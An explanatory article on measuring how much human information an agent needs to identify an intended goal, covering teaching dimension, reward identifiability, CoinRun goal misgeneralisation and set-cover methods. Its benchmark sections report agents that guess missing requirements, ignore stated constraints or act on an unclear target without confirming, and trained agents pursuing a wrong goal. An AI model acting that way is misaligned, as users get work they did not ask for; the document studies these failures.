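# How much human information an agent needs to identify its goal, and how to measure it

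## The problem: one intended goal among many possible ones

When a person gives a task to an agent, such as a robot or a language model that can use a computer, the instructions usually fit more than one goal. Someone who points at a large red box and says "load those" may mean the red boxes, the large boxes or everything on that shelf. The agent can guess from experience, but to be sure, it needs more information from the person, such as examples, answers to questions or a fuller description. Since about 1990, computer scientists have studied the minimum information needed, mostly in a field called machine teaching, which looks for the best examples a teacher could choose. This minimum might also help with evaluation. People can't tell from the score alone whether a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) measures if an agent learned what they wanted from it or only if it is good at the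 tasks.

A *goal* here is whatever the human wants done, written precisely enough to check. It can be a rule, a labelling of cases as right or wrong, or a reward function, which is a formula that scores behaviour or its results.

### Lacking the ability and lacking the goal

An agent can fail because it cannot do the task or because it does not know which task the person meant. An agent asked to load a truck might load the wrong boxes for either reason, and the result would look the same. We can tell the two apart by running the same agent on the same task twice, once with the full goal described and once with part of it withheld. If the agent succeeds only with the full description, it is able to do the task and failed because it lacked information about the goal.

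*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 programming and database tasks built on this plan. Annotators removed or made vague three to five pieces of information in each task, such as how short a racing pit stop must be to count as "quick". Agents could recover a missing piece through a question tool, which answered only questions about one of the gaps. With all the information supplied, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.7% of the database tasks in at least one of three attempts. When it had to notice the gaps and ask, it solved 39.3%. GPT-5.3-Codex fell from 86.0% to 5.3%. Inability to write database queries can't explain drops that large, because both models solved most of the tasks when they had the information. Newer models have since replaced both and may well ask better questions.

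That drop combines the effect of not having the information with the effect of not realising it was missing. Trinh and colleagues included a third condition that helps separate the two, in which models attempted the incomplete tasks without a question tool. Scores were close to zero, which shows the effect of not having the information. Whatever a model regains with the tool reflects how well it spots gaps and asks about them.

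The effect also depends on what kind of information is withheld. *AM-Bench* (2026) compares agents on full and incomplete instructions. When the goal was missing or ambiguous, the rate of completed tasks fell by 57.2 percentage points, though in some of those runs the agent stopped to ask for the missing information, which is a reasonable response. When the constraints were unclear, completion fell by only 2.1 points, but compliance with the constraints fell by 73.0 points. Those agents mostly finished the task but not in the way the user wanted, a failure that a benchmark measuring only completion would have missed almost entirely. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) reports a similar result on 69 tasks that involve operating live software systems. When the target of an instruction was unclear, agents tended to pick one and proceed without confirming it. The paper treats capability and restraint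 under unclear instructions as separate properties of a system.

### Six goals for sorting parcels

In a toy example, a depot handles parcels with three features. Each parcel is red or blue, square or round, and large or small, which makes eight kinds of parcel. A worker wants an agent to pick out the parcels with one particular feature value. The six possible goals are red, blue, square, round, large and small, and the agent knows that the worker's goal is one of them.

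That list is the *goal class*, which contains every goal considered possible before the human says anything. If the worker wants red parcels, the other five are the *alternative goals*, which the agent might mistake for the intended one. An *example* is a case together with the human's correct label for it, here a parcel marked "accept" or "reject". The *version space* is the set of goals in the class that are consistent with everything the human has said so far. It starts with all six and shrinks as examples rule goals out.

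Suppose the worker wants red parcels and may choose which ones to show.

| What the agent has been shown | Version space |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | red, blue, square, round, large, small |
| A red square large parcel, accepted | red, square, large |
| Then a red round small parcel, accepted | red |

The accepted red, square, large parcel rules out blue, round and small, since a worker with any of those goals would have rejected it. The second accepted parcel is red, round and small, which rules out square and large. These two examples are a *teaching set* for red because it is the only goal in the class consistent with both. One example is not enough, because each parcel has three feature values. An "accept" leaves three possible goals, and a "reject" leaves the three opposite ones.

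The *teaching dimension* of a goal is the size of its smallest teaching set. The teaching dimension of a class is that of its hardest goal. In the parcel example, the class and every goal in it have the same teaching dimension, because all six goals need two examples. *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners* (Liu and Zhu, 2015) gives a small class in which some goals need fewer examples than others. Each rule in the class accepts every whole number from 1 to 10 that is at or above a threshold, which can be any whole number from 1 to 11. Teaching the threshold 9 takes two examples, showing that 8 is rejected and 9 is accepted. Teaching the threshold 11, which accepts nothing, takes only one, showing that 10 is rejected. The teaching dimension is therefore 1 for the two end thresholds, 2 for the other nine, and 2 for the class.

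If the agent chooses the parcels instead of the worker, it points at one and asks whether to accept it. A question that the agent chooses and the human answers is a *query*. Two queries aren't always enough, because two yes/no answers have only four possible combinations and there are six goals. Three are enough. Whatever parcel the agent asks about first, three goals remain, for example red, square and large. The agent then asks about a red, round, small parcel. A "yes" means the goal is red. A "no" leaves square and large, and a third query about a square, small parcel decides between them. If all six goals are equally likely, the agent needs 2.67 queries on average and three at worst, compared with two for the teacher.

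If labelled parcels arrive at random, the agent needs 3.67 of them on average. There is no upper limit, because any number of parcels in a row can fail to separate the last two goals.

The teacher is faster because it already knows the goal. An agent that asks about the red round small parcel doesn't know what the label will be, while a worker who wants red parcels can pick that parcel knowing the label. The choice of parcels therefore carries information beyond the labels, which is how two labels can identify one goal among six. With six goals the teacher needs only one fewer parcel than the agent, but the gap grows quickly as the number of goals increases. For a threshold with a thousand possible positions, the teacher still needs at most two examples, one on each side of the threshold, while an agent asking its own questions needs ten. *Machine Teaching for Bayesian Learners in the Exponential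 Family* (Zhu, 2013) covers the continuous case, where the threshold can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The learner's error shrinks roughly as 1/*n* with *n* random examples, and as 1/2ⁿ with *n* well-chosen queries that repeatedly halve the interval. A teacher can make the error as small as desired with two examples.

Identifying a goal through queries never takes fewer labeled cases than teaching it with the best examples. Goldman and Kearns (1992) prove in *On the Complexity of Teaching* that the number of queries an agent needs to identify any goal in the class is at least the teaching dimension. If a run of queries and answers leaves only one goal, those labeled cases form a teaching set, so there can't be fewer of them than in the smallest teaching set for that goal.

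One example can rule out a single goal or nearly all of them, so the number of examples is a poor measure for comparing tasks. The usual unit is the *bit*, the information that halves a set of equally likely possibilities. The worker's first parcel cut six goals to three, so it gave one bit. *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (Mirenzi and Admoni, 2026) uses bits to compare teachers and queries for a robot that learns a reward function from pairs of behaviours, one better than the other. A query the robot picks yields at most one bit on average, because the robot does not know the answer in advance. A teacher who knows the reward function can pick a pair that removes, for instance, three quarters of the remaining possibilities, which is two bits. In the paper's simulations, a robot with an ideal teacher, one who also knew exactly what the robot had learned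 so far, needed about half as many rounds.

The worker and the agent could cheat by agreeing on a code beforehand, because the depot has eight kinds of parcel and only six goals. For example, a large round blue parcel could mean "red" and a small round blue one could mean "square". One parcel would then be enough to identify the goal, whatever its label. Goldman and Kearns rule this out by requiring that the examples work for any learner that keeps to goals consistent with the labels, including one that doesn't know the code. Later researchers have loosened this requirement in several ways and found that fewer examples are then needed.

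### Where the definitions come from

The oldest of these ideas is the version space, which Mitchell (1977) introduced in *Version Spaces* as a way for a program to learn rules from positive and negative cases. The program keeps track of all the rules that fit and strikes out those that conflict with each new case. Mitchell discussed it in the context of Meta-DENDRAL, a program that learned rules in chemical spectroscopy, where nobody chose the cases to help the learner. Two groups independently added a helpful teacher around 1990. Shinohara and Miyano (1990), in *Teachability in Computational Learning*, called a class "teachable by examples" if a reasonably small set of examples leads every consistent learner to the right member, and they called such a set a "key". Goldman and Kearns (presented in 1991, journal version 1995) built on earlier research by Goldman, Rivest and Schapire on learning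 directed by a teacher, and gave the minimum number of examples its present name, the "teaching dimension". A third group, Anthony and colleagues, called the same number for a single goal the "specification number". *The No-Clash Teaching Dimension is Bounded by VC Dimension* (2026) still starts from this definition, and credits both Shinohara and Miyano and Goldman and Kearns.

These works are about concepts, meaning rules that sort cases into positive and negative, rather than what an agent should do. The mathematics also applies to a goal as long as someone can write it as such a rule, which is easy for parcels and much harder for "tidy up this codebase".

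### Two questions about the minimum

The amount of human information needed to single out the intended goal depends on the goal class and on how much the agent has to get right. Two examples are enough for the parcels, but goals people actually care about could require an enormous amount. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies a designer who sends a very capable agent a message about the designer's true preferences. The agent uses the message to build the reward function it will pursue, so the message can't be shorter, in bits, than the information that this reward function contains about the true preferences. The paper proves that, under certain conditions on the environment, a fixed reward function that scores only outcomes is safe only if the designer supplies an impractically large number of bits. Those conditions are open to dispute.

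That figure can't show that a benchmark tests whether an agent learned the goal, because an agent can score well without identifying it. If a goal takes at least two examples to identify, an agent that has received none can't have identified it, but a good score after two doesn't show that the agent used them. Suppose the intended goal is "red" and the depot tests its agent only on red square large parcels and blue round small ones. An agent that believes the goal is "large" gets every parcel right. Or suppose the test includes all eight kinds of parcel equally often, but the intended goal is always "red". An agent whose designers noticed this can ignore the examples and still score 100%. An agent that guesses at random among the six goals gets half the parcels right on average, because a wrong goal about shape or size agrees with "red" on half of them.

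Real benchmarks have had the same problem. Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021), in *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that researchers often test methods for learning from human feedback in environments that already reveal the goal. In many Atari games, an agent that does not play towards winning gets stuck or dies, so agents driven purely by curiosity, with no reward signal, tend to score well. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, an agent that received the same reward at every step reached about a third of expert performance. A constant reward contains no information about what the designers want, but it favours staying upright for longer, which is most of what the Hopper score measures. Someone comparing two feedback methods on these tasks could easily credit the feedback with a result that the environment produced, and then be surprised when the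 method fails where several goals are equally natural.

Language-model agents also have information that nobody gave them for the task, because their training has taught them what people usually want. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured something close to this by deleting information from tasks on which agents had already shown basic competence, then running the agents several times on each incomplete version. Of 233 incomplete versions of simulated office tasks, the agents failed every run on 146. They reliably filled in the missing part and succeeded on 15, and succeeded in only some runs on another 54. So for 69 of the 233 (about 30%), a passing run would not prove that anyone had told the agent the missing part. Trinh and colleagues criticize benchmarks that score only the final result for the same reason, since an agent that correctly guesses a missing requirement gets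 the same score as one that asked.

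## Listing the alternative goals and deciding which count as the same

Two examples were enough to identify "red" only because the agent knew the worker had one of six goals. With a longer list, the worker might have needed more examples. Calculating the minimum therefore requires first writing down the goal class and deciding which goals in it are different enough to be worth telling apart.

### Three ways to write the goal class

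The simplest way to specify the alternative goals is to list them explicitly. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) used such a list to check whether paths through a 20-by-20 grid looked like the pursuit of some goal. Their list had one goal for each square an agent could reach, plus the goal of reaching a marked target wherever it was, and they treated all the goals as equally likely. A computer can test every goal on such a list against every example, but the list contains only the goals its author thought of. Without the marked-target goal, no single goal on the list would have fitted an agent that follows the target when it moves. Langosco and colleagues also warn that it is generally hard to say how likely each goal is, and that the calculation soon becomes intractable in large environments.

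Weighted sums of features cover far more goals. A feature is a measurable property of a situation, such as whether a robot is standing on grass. With *k* features, the reward is *R*(*s*) = *w*₁φ₁(*s*) + … + *w*ₖφₖ(*s*), the sum of each feature multiplied by its weight. The class contains every possible choice of weights, so *k* numbers describe any goal in it. It leaves out every goal that depends on a property nobody made into a feature. Brown and Niekum (2019), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, rightly say the format is not restrictive, since a feature can be as complicated a function of the situation as you like, but someone still has to choose the features and can forget one as easily as an entry on a list. This format also takes more computing, because comparing a set of weights with someone's behaviour means working out how often each feature would come up under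 different actions.

The broadest class contains every program that computes a reward function. Each extra bit of program length halves the prior, which is how likely the agent takes a goal to be before it hears from the human. This class includes the intended goal if a computer can check that goal. But no algorithm can find the length of the shortest program for every goal, and the length also depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) point out in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that changing the language changes all lengths by at most a constant, but that this constant can be as large as you like. For example, a language could be designed so that the one-character program "0" computes any chosen goal. Examples also can't narrow this class down to one goal in an open-ended world. "Accept red parcels" and "accept red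 parcels until 2040" agree on every parcel that anyone can show the agent today, and the prior makes the first more likely without ruling out the second.

### Leaving out the true goal, or adding silly ones

Suppose the worker at the depot wants parcels that are both red and large, which is not one of the six goals. The worker accepts a large red square parcel and rejects a small red square one. Only "large" fits both labels, so the version space has one member. By the usual count the agent has identified the goal, and it will go on to accept large blue parcels. If the worker also rejected a large blue parcel, no goal would be left. An empty version space means something is wrong with the class or the labels, but the agent discovers this only if someone happens to show it a parcel that rules out the last goal. Armstrong and Mindermann mention the same danger for reward functions, where a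 wrong model of what a person wants can produce terrible decisions with high confidence.

Padding the list, by contrast, raises the minimum number of examples. Suppose we add eight goals to the original six, each of which disagrees with "red" on a different one of the eight kinds of parcel and agrees on the other seven. Hardly any depot would want goals such as "red parcels, except small round ones", but a worker who wants red parcels must now show all eight kinds to rule them out. The minimum rises from two examples to eight, although the worker's goal hasn't changed. The class of all programs already includes these extra goals, since programs can produce all 256 ways of labelling the eight kinds.

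A prior reduces the damage, because an agent that starts out thinking the eight odd goals very unlikely can act on "red" after two well-chosen examples and rarely be wrong. But someone still has to decide how unlikely those goals are, which is the same judgement about plausibility. There is therefore no neutral goal class, and a minimum means little unless it is reported with the class and the prior. Adding alternatives can raise the number of examples a goal needs but never lower it, so a benchmark designer who wants to say "no agent can know the goal with less information than this" should worry most about padding the class with implausible goals.

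### Why nobody can recover the exact reward function

Even a perfect list of reward functions will contain many that fit the same behaviour. Ng and Russell found this in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), where the task is to work out a reward function from behaviour that is optimal for it. Some of the reward functions that fit are trivial. Doubling every reward doesn't change which behaviour is best, and a reward of zero everywhere makes all behaviour equally good, so it fits whatever the person does.

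Other reward functions can look nothing like the original and still make the same behaviour best. One way to construct them is to assign each place a number, add that number (discounted by one step) to the agent's reward when it arrives, and subtract the number when it leaves. Along any route, these changes cancel except for the subtraction at the starting place. The agent can't avoid that subtraction, so the same behaviour is best under both reward functions, and no number of demonstrations will distinguish them.

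The human doesn't have to supply infinite information, because the agent doesn't need to distinguish between goals that lead to the same acceptable behaviour. These are *equivalent goals*, and it is sensible to teach the agent only which set of them contains the human's goal. Brown and Niekum accordingly look for the fewest demonstrations after which the learner's behaviour scores as well as the teacher's under the teacher's reward function.

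With weighted features, a set of simple conditions describes the reward functions that fit a teacher's behaviour. In each situation *s*, the teacher's action *a* must be at least as good as every other action *b*. Let μ(*s*,*a*) be the list of how much of each feature the agent can expect to collect if it takes action *a* and then does what the teacher would do, with later steps counting for less. The condition is then

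*w* · (μ(*s*,*a*) − μ(*s*,*b*)) ≥ 0.

Each such inequality restricts the possible weights to one side of a flat boundary, a region called a half-space. The weights that satisfy every inequality are the ones that make the teacher's behaviour optimal.

### The six-cell grid

Brown and Niekum illustrate this with a grid small enough to work by hand.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
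| **Top** | white (task ends here) | grey | white |
| **Bottom** | white | white | white |

The agent moves up, down, left or right, and stays put if it hits the edge. It collects the weight *w*₀ for each white cell it visits, including the last, and *w*₁ for the grey cell. Each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. The teacher always heads for the top left cell but avoids the grey cell, even from the top right, where that means going all the way round.

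What must the weights be for this to be the best behaviour? First, *w*₀ can't be positive, or the agent would bump into a wall forever to collect more reward. The other condition comes from the top right cell. Going round visits five white cells, and the short cut visits a white cell, the grey one and the final white one. For the detour to be at least as good,

*w*₀(1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + 0.9⁴) ≥ *w*₀ + 0.9*w*₁ + 0.9²*w*₀.

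Cancelling the shared terms and dividing by 0.9 gives (1 + 0.9² + 0.9³)*w*₀ ≥ *w*₁, or 2.539*w*₀ ≥ *w*₁. If a white cell has a reward of −1, the grey cell's reward must be −2.539 or lower. All the other comparisons follow from these two conditions.

If the learner sees only one demonstration, how much it can conclude depends on where that demonstration starts. Doubling both weights changes nothing, so only their direction matters. The last column below shows what share of all directions remains possible after the demonstration.

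| Start | Route shown | What the learner can conclude | Directions left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bottom left | up | *w*₀ ≤ 0 and *w*₁ ≤ 0 | 25% |
| Bottom right | left, left, up | *w*₀ ≤ 0 and *w*₁ ≤ *w*₀ | 12.5% |
| Top right | down, left, left, up | *w*₀ ≤ 0 and *w*₁ ≤ 2.539*w*₀ | 6.0% |

From the bottom right, the teacher's route through white cells is as long as a route through the grey cell, so it shows only that grey is no better than white. From the top right, the teacher walks two extra cells to avoid grey, which shows that grey is bad enough to justify the detour. If the true weights are −1 for white and −3 for grey, a learner that has seen only the bottom right demonstration might settle on −1 and −2, which also fit. Starting from the top right, that learner would take the short cut through grey, because its weights give the short cut a return of −3.61 and the detour −4.10.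 A single demonstration from the top right gives every condition on the weights that the teacher's whole policy gives. For larger tasks, Brown and Niekum's algorithm looks for the fewest demonstrations that together give all the conditions from the whole policy.

*Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2021) uses the same grid to show that a reward function on the edge of one of these regions can fit the teacher's behaviour without being equivalent to the teacher's goal. If white cells give zero reward and grey cells give negative reward, the teacher's route is optimal, but so is wandering around the white cells forever. The 2019 paper excluded only reward functions that are the same in every cell, so it did not exclude this one. The later paper requires *every* optimal behaviour under the learner's reward function to be optimal under the human's as well. In the grid,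 that means replacing both "≤" signs with "<".

### Equivalent for what?

Weights of (−1, −3) and (−1, −4) are equivalent in the six-cell grid because both send the agent round the grey cell. If the grid gains a third row and a wall in its centre cell, the detour becomes two cells longer, and the agent takes it only if the grey cell's penalty is at least 3.786. The first weights then send the agent through the grey cell, while the second still send it round. Whether two goals are equivalent therefore depends on the environment where the agent will work, so anyone calculating the minimum has to specify that environment too.

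*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) examines, for several kinds of human data, which reward functions would produce exactly the same data and which would lead to the same result in a given use. The data are good enough for that use if any two reward functions that produce the same data also lead to the same result.

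Most kinds of data are enough if the agent only needs to find the best behaviour in the same environment. For instance, unlimited demonstrations from an optimal teacher fit many reward functions, but the same behaviour is best under all of them, provided that the teacher covers every situation and sometimes takes each of the best actions.

The exception is comparisons by a person who never makes a mistake, because they tell the learner the order of the outcomes but not their values. Suppose such a person ranks three outcomes whose true values are 0, 5 and 8. Values of 0, 3 and 8 would give the same ranking. But suppose an agent must choose between the middle outcome for certain and an even chance of the other two, which is worth 4 on average. It should take the certain outcome if the middle value is 5 and gamble if it is 3.

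A person who makes mistakes can be more informative than one who doesn't. If they err more often as two options get closer in value, and the error rate follows a known formula, the learner can use that rate to work out how far apart the options are. With unlimited comparisons of short stretches of behaviour, the learner could recover the rewards of everything that can happen in the environment. Skalse and colleagues note that this relies heavily on the errors having that exact form, which I wouldn't expect of real people.

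The problem gets much worse when the agent learns in one environment and works in another. Many kinds of data determine only the average reward that an action brings in the training environment. If a robot's left turn always succeeds in training, the data contain nothing about how bad it is to skid off the path. The learned reward function could then give skidding any value, and that value matters on a wet road, where the robot can skid. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever actions have different effects in the two environments, the learned reward can be arbitrary. Their proof applies only to reward functions that depend on where an action leads, not to simpler ones.

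Data from several environments can help, just as the deeper grid separates −3 from −4. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) prove that demonstrations in sufficiently different environments, or with two different discount rates, determine the reward function up to a constant. Their result assumes that demonstrators randomise somewhat and favour better actions.

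These results mostly concern unlimited data. They show which goals no amount of a given kind of data could separate, so a designer should merge those goals or find another way to distinguish them. They don't show how many examples are needed to separate the rest, which Skalse and colleagues list as future work.

### Telling a goal apart from a mistake

In the examples so far, the worker labelled parcels correctly and the teacher in the grid took the best route. But a worker who accepts exactly the red parcels might want blue ones and get every label wrong. Even labels for all eight kinds of parcel would not distinguish this worker from one who wants red parcels and labels them correctly.

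Armstrong and Mindermann turn this into a general argument. They describe a person by a reward function *R* and a "planner" *p*, which turns a reward function into behaviour and includes all the person's skills, biases and errors. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, *p*(*R*). Even if the observer knew exactly what the person would do in every possible situation, any reward function would still be possible, because for each one there is a planner that turns it into that behaviour. Watching the person in more environments doesn't help here, although it does with the ambiguity in the grid.

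The natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this doesn't work, at least when simplicity means the length of the shortest program. Here are three explanations that fit any behaviour whatsoever:

- The person has no preferences and just behaves this way.
- Whatever the person does is what they get rewarded for, and they always take the largest immediate reward.
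- Whatever the person does is what they get penalised for, and they always take the worst option.

All three explanations are about as short as an explanation can be, since each adds very little to a description of the behaviour itself. A realistic explanation is longer because it has to describe real human biases, such as how much irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for things, an effect that is apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. So the preference for simplicity probably favours the silly explanations. Flipping the signs of both the goal and the planner in the right explanation also gives one of about the same length, in which the person wants the exact opposite of what they really want and is terrible at getting it.

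The sign-flip argument is the more solid of the two. It needs only a programming language in which flipping a sign takes little code, as it does in any normal language. The authors argue informally that realistic explanations are longer, and they label this a conjecture. You could avoid both arguments by picking a strange language in which the right explanation is very short, but you would have to know the right explanation to pick it. The authors also sketch a proof that taking running time into account doesn't help.

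In the paper's less abstract poker example, Alice holds a very strong hand and calls Bob's bet. Maybe she wants money and has worked out that Bob's cards are probably worse. Or maybe she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win, and has concluded from his confident manner that he has the one hand that beats hers. These opposite goals lead to the same action. Most people would say we could find out which goal she has by watching her in other games, for example one where she knows Bob's cards. The paper says this would work in practice, but because we already make a lot of assumptions about how people think.

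People often agree when they judge each other's goals and mistakes, so they must share assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*, and their answer to the problem is that any system for learning human goals has to build some in. One common choice is to assume that people act optimally. Another is to assume that they make random errors, which become rarer as the stakes rise. The second fits human behaviour better, but it still fails when people are systematically wrong.

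Defining an example as a case with the human's *correct* label is an assumption of this kind. Without any assumption about the labels' accuracy, no number of labels is enough for the parcel task, so the minimums of two and eight no longer hold. A weaker assumption would also work, such as that the worker gets each label right nine times out of ten, but the agent would then need more examples to be reasonably sure. Whichever assumption is used should be reported with the figure, alongside the goal class.

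### CoinRun: two goals left standing

Langosco and colleagues ran the best-known experiment in which training failed to separate two goals. They used CoinRun, a simple platform game in which the agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and gets a reward of 10 for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. They trained an agent on 100,000 generated levels, all with the coin at the far right, then tested it on levels with the coin in a random place. The agent still avoided the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

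The reward function was right in every training level, but "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward in all of them, so both goals were still in the version space after 100,000 levels. Under the general definition in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), a training environment is ambiguous between two goals if the same behaviour is optimal for both in every training situation. Training in such an environment may produce an agent that pursues the wrong goal elsewhere, which is called goal misgeneralisation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still uses the moved coin to explain it.

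Considering only two goals was itself a choice of goal class. The agent might instead have learned to go to the wall at the end of the level. To check, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, and the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there, which fits "go right" but not "go to the wall". However, the part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest values just before the wall, so it had learned a different substitute for the coin than the part that chooses actions.

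The data can't distinguish between the surviving goals, so which one an agent ends up with depends on the learner. In another of their experiments, an agent trained to find a yellow line in a maze had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Such preferences may be predictable. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests agents from more than 100 training pipelines, each in over 250 unfamiliar environments, and presents a method that uses the training pipeline to predict their behaviour. The predictions fit the results well. If the method also works more widely, a designer could treat the learner's preferences as its prior and provide human information only where they favour the wrong goal.

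Moving the coin in some of the training levels mostly fixed the problem. Randomly placing it in 2% of levels made the agent go for the coin far more often, and higher percentages helped further. In a replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents that trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to find them everywhere.

A learner that ruled out every goal inconsistent with the data would have needed only one level with the coin well off the route to the right, whereas 2% of 100,000 levels is 2,000. The gap exists partly because ordinary training maximises the average score. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues prove in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) that this can produce an agent with the wrong goal. If scores run from 0 to 1 and only 1% of levels separate the two goals, an agent that always pursues the wrong one loses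 at most 0.01 on average, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best average score can produce this agent.

Experiments by Abdel Sadek and colleagues support this. In two of three maze games, agents pursued the wrong goal until about 10% of training levels distinguished it from the right one. In the third, 1% was enough. Nobody had tested percentages between 0 and 2 in CoinRun, so its threshold could be even lower. They also tried training that seeks out levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. In one maze where ordinary training needed 10%, this method worked with 1%. It was less reliable in the most complex game, where one version did worse than ordinary training because it estimated the best possible score badly. The method also assumes the reward is correct in those rare levels, so a human still has to supply the information that separates the goals.

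Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) reduced the human information needed in *CoinRun* to one bit. Their system, a proprietary algorithm from the company Aligned AI, explored 50 levels with moved coins and no rewards, and produced two candidate reward functions, roughly "get the coin" and "go right". A human could then look at one picture for each and choose. After further training on the chosen one, the agent got the coin in 71.7% of new levels. A standard agent got it in 59.1%, only slightly more often than an agent that always moves right (55.5%). An agent that pursued both candidates at once, without the human's answer, got it in 65.4%. So about half of the improvement over the standard agent didn't depend on that answer, and some of the improvement may come from practice on levels like those in the test, which the standard agent never had.

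One bit was enough because the system had already narrowed the goal class to two goals. Picking the picture with the coin rules out "go right", but it wouldn't reveal whether the agent should collect coins or, like the agent in the maze, anything yellow.

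## Finding the smallest set of examples that identifies a goal

Once a designer has written down the goal class and merged the equivalent goals, they can use a table to find the smallest teaching set. The table has a row for each goal and a column for each case the human could label, and each cell holds the label that goal gives that case. For each case, the designer notes which alternatives would label it differently from the intended goal. Showing the agent the case with the intended goal's label rules out exactly those alternatives, so the smallest teaching set is the fewest cases that together rule out every alternative.

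### Six goals and four files

Suppose someone asks an agent to clear out a downloads folder and means "delete the old files". The agent can think of five other things they might mean. The person can label any of four files:

- an old screenshot that nobody has opened
- an old installer, which is large, has been opened and is a duplicate
- a new installer, which is large and which nobody has opened
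- a new video, which is large and which someone has watched

| Goal: delete the… | Old screenshot | Old installer | New installer | New video | Fewest examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| old files | delete | delete | keep | keep | 2 |
| large files | keep | delete | delete | delete | 1 |
| installers | keep | delete | delete | keep | 3 |
| duplicates | keep | delete | keep | keep | 2 |
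| never-opened files | delete | keep | delete | keep | 2 |
| screenshots | delete | keep | keep | keep | 2 |

Deleting the old screenshot rules out "large files", "installers" and "duplicates", because a person with any of those goals would keep it. Deleting the old installer rules out the other two alternatives, so these two examples identify "old files".

One example can't identify "old files", because only the old screenshot separates it from "duplicates" and only the old installer separates it from "screenshots". The same check works in much bigger tables. If a designer can find five alternatives to a goal and no case rules out more than one of them, the goal needs at least five examples. "Installers" needs three for this reason. Only the new video rules out "large files", only the new installer rules out "duplicates", and neither rules out "never-opened files".

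The teaching dimension of this class is therefore three, and the average over the six goals is two.

### Why large tables are hard

In computer science, this is the *set cover* problem: finding the fewest sets in a collection that together contain every item. Here the items are the alternatives, and each case is the set of alternatives it rules out. Any set-cover problem can also be translated into a problem of this kind. Each set becomes a case, and each item becomes an alternative that accepts only the cases whose sets contain that item. The intended goal rejects every case, so its smallest teaching set is the smallest cover.

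A fast way to find smallest teaching sets would also solve set cover, which is NP-hard. No known algorithm solves every instance in time polynomial in the size of the table. Trying every combination soon becomes impractical, since 100 cases contain about 17 trillion sets of ten. But NP-hardness concerns the worst cases, and ordinary optimisation software can often find a smallest set even for large tables.

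The usual shortcut is the *greedy method*, which repeatedly picks the example that rules out the most remaining alternatives until none are left. It can miss the smallest set. In the folder, the old screenshot and the new installer each rule out three alternatives to "old files". If the method breaks the tie in favour of the new installer, "duplicates" and "screenshots" remain, and each takes a separate file to rule out, so the method uses three examples when two would have been enough.

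The number of extra cases the greedy method can choose is limited. Suppose there are *m* alternatives and the smallest teaching set has *k* cases. Together, those *k* cases rule out every alternative, so at any point at least one of them rules out 1/*k* or more of the alternatives still left. The greedy choice rules out at least as many. After *t* choices, at most *m*(1 − 1/*k*)ᵗ alternatives remain, which is less than *m*·e^(−*t*/*k*). Once *t* reaches *k* ln *m*, that is less than one, so no alternatives remain and the greedy method has used at most *k* ln *m* cases, rounded up. With 1,000 alternatives, ln *m* is about 6.9, so the greedy method uses at most about seven times the minimum number of cases.

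In general, no fast method can do much better, because it is NP-hard to guarantee a set within *c* ln *m* times the minimum size for any constant *c* below one. The problem is hard even when each alternative differs from the intended goal on exactly two cases, a version mathematicians call vertex cover. For this version, a designer can repeatedly pick an alternative that is still possible and show both cases where it differs from the goal. This uses at most twice the minimum number of examples, because the alternatives picked have no cases in common and each needs at least one example. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a set of proofs by an OpenAI model, includes a proof that guaranteeing any fixed factor below two is NP-hard.

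The greedy method finds a number of examples that is enough to identify the goal. To claim that an agent can't do it with fewer, a benchmark designer also needs a lower bound. If the greedy method uses 20 examples to rule out 1,000 alternatives, its guarantee implies only that the minimum is at least three. A simple count can give a much stronger bound. If no example rules out more than 50 of the 1,000 alternatives, every teaching set needs at least 20 examples, so the greedy method has found the minimum.

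### Conjunctions and boxes

Some goal classes are regular enough that we don't need to build the table. One is the class of *conjunctions*, which accept the cases that meet every condition on a list, such as "red and large". Suppose each case has *n* yes/no features and the goal has conditions on *r* of them. The teacher first shows two accepted cases that differ in all the other features. A condition on any of those features would have rejected one of the two cases, so the agent learns that those features don't matter. The teacher then shows *r* rejected cases, each breaking a different one of the conditions and meeting the rest, so the agent learns that every condition matters.

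That makes *r* + 2 examples, and no smaller set works. An agent that leaves out one condition mislabels only the cases that break that condition alone, so each condition needs its own rejected case. An agent that adds a condition on an irrelevant feature mislabels only the accepted cases that fail the added condition, so the teacher has to show at least two accepted cases, one with each value of that feature. A goal with conditions on all *n* features has only one accepted case, so it takes *n* + 1 examples. With 20 features there are about 3.5 billion conjunctions, but five examples are enough to identify a goal with three conditions.

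*Axis-aligned boxes* accept a case if each of its measurements lies within a range, for example parcels that weigh 2 to 5 kg and are 30 to 60 cm long. With *d* measurements in whole units, the teacher shows two opposite corners of the box, both accepted, and one rejected point just outside each of the 2*d* sides. This takes 2*d* + 2 examples, or six for a rectangle. The corners show that the box is at least this big, and the rejected points show that it is no bigger.

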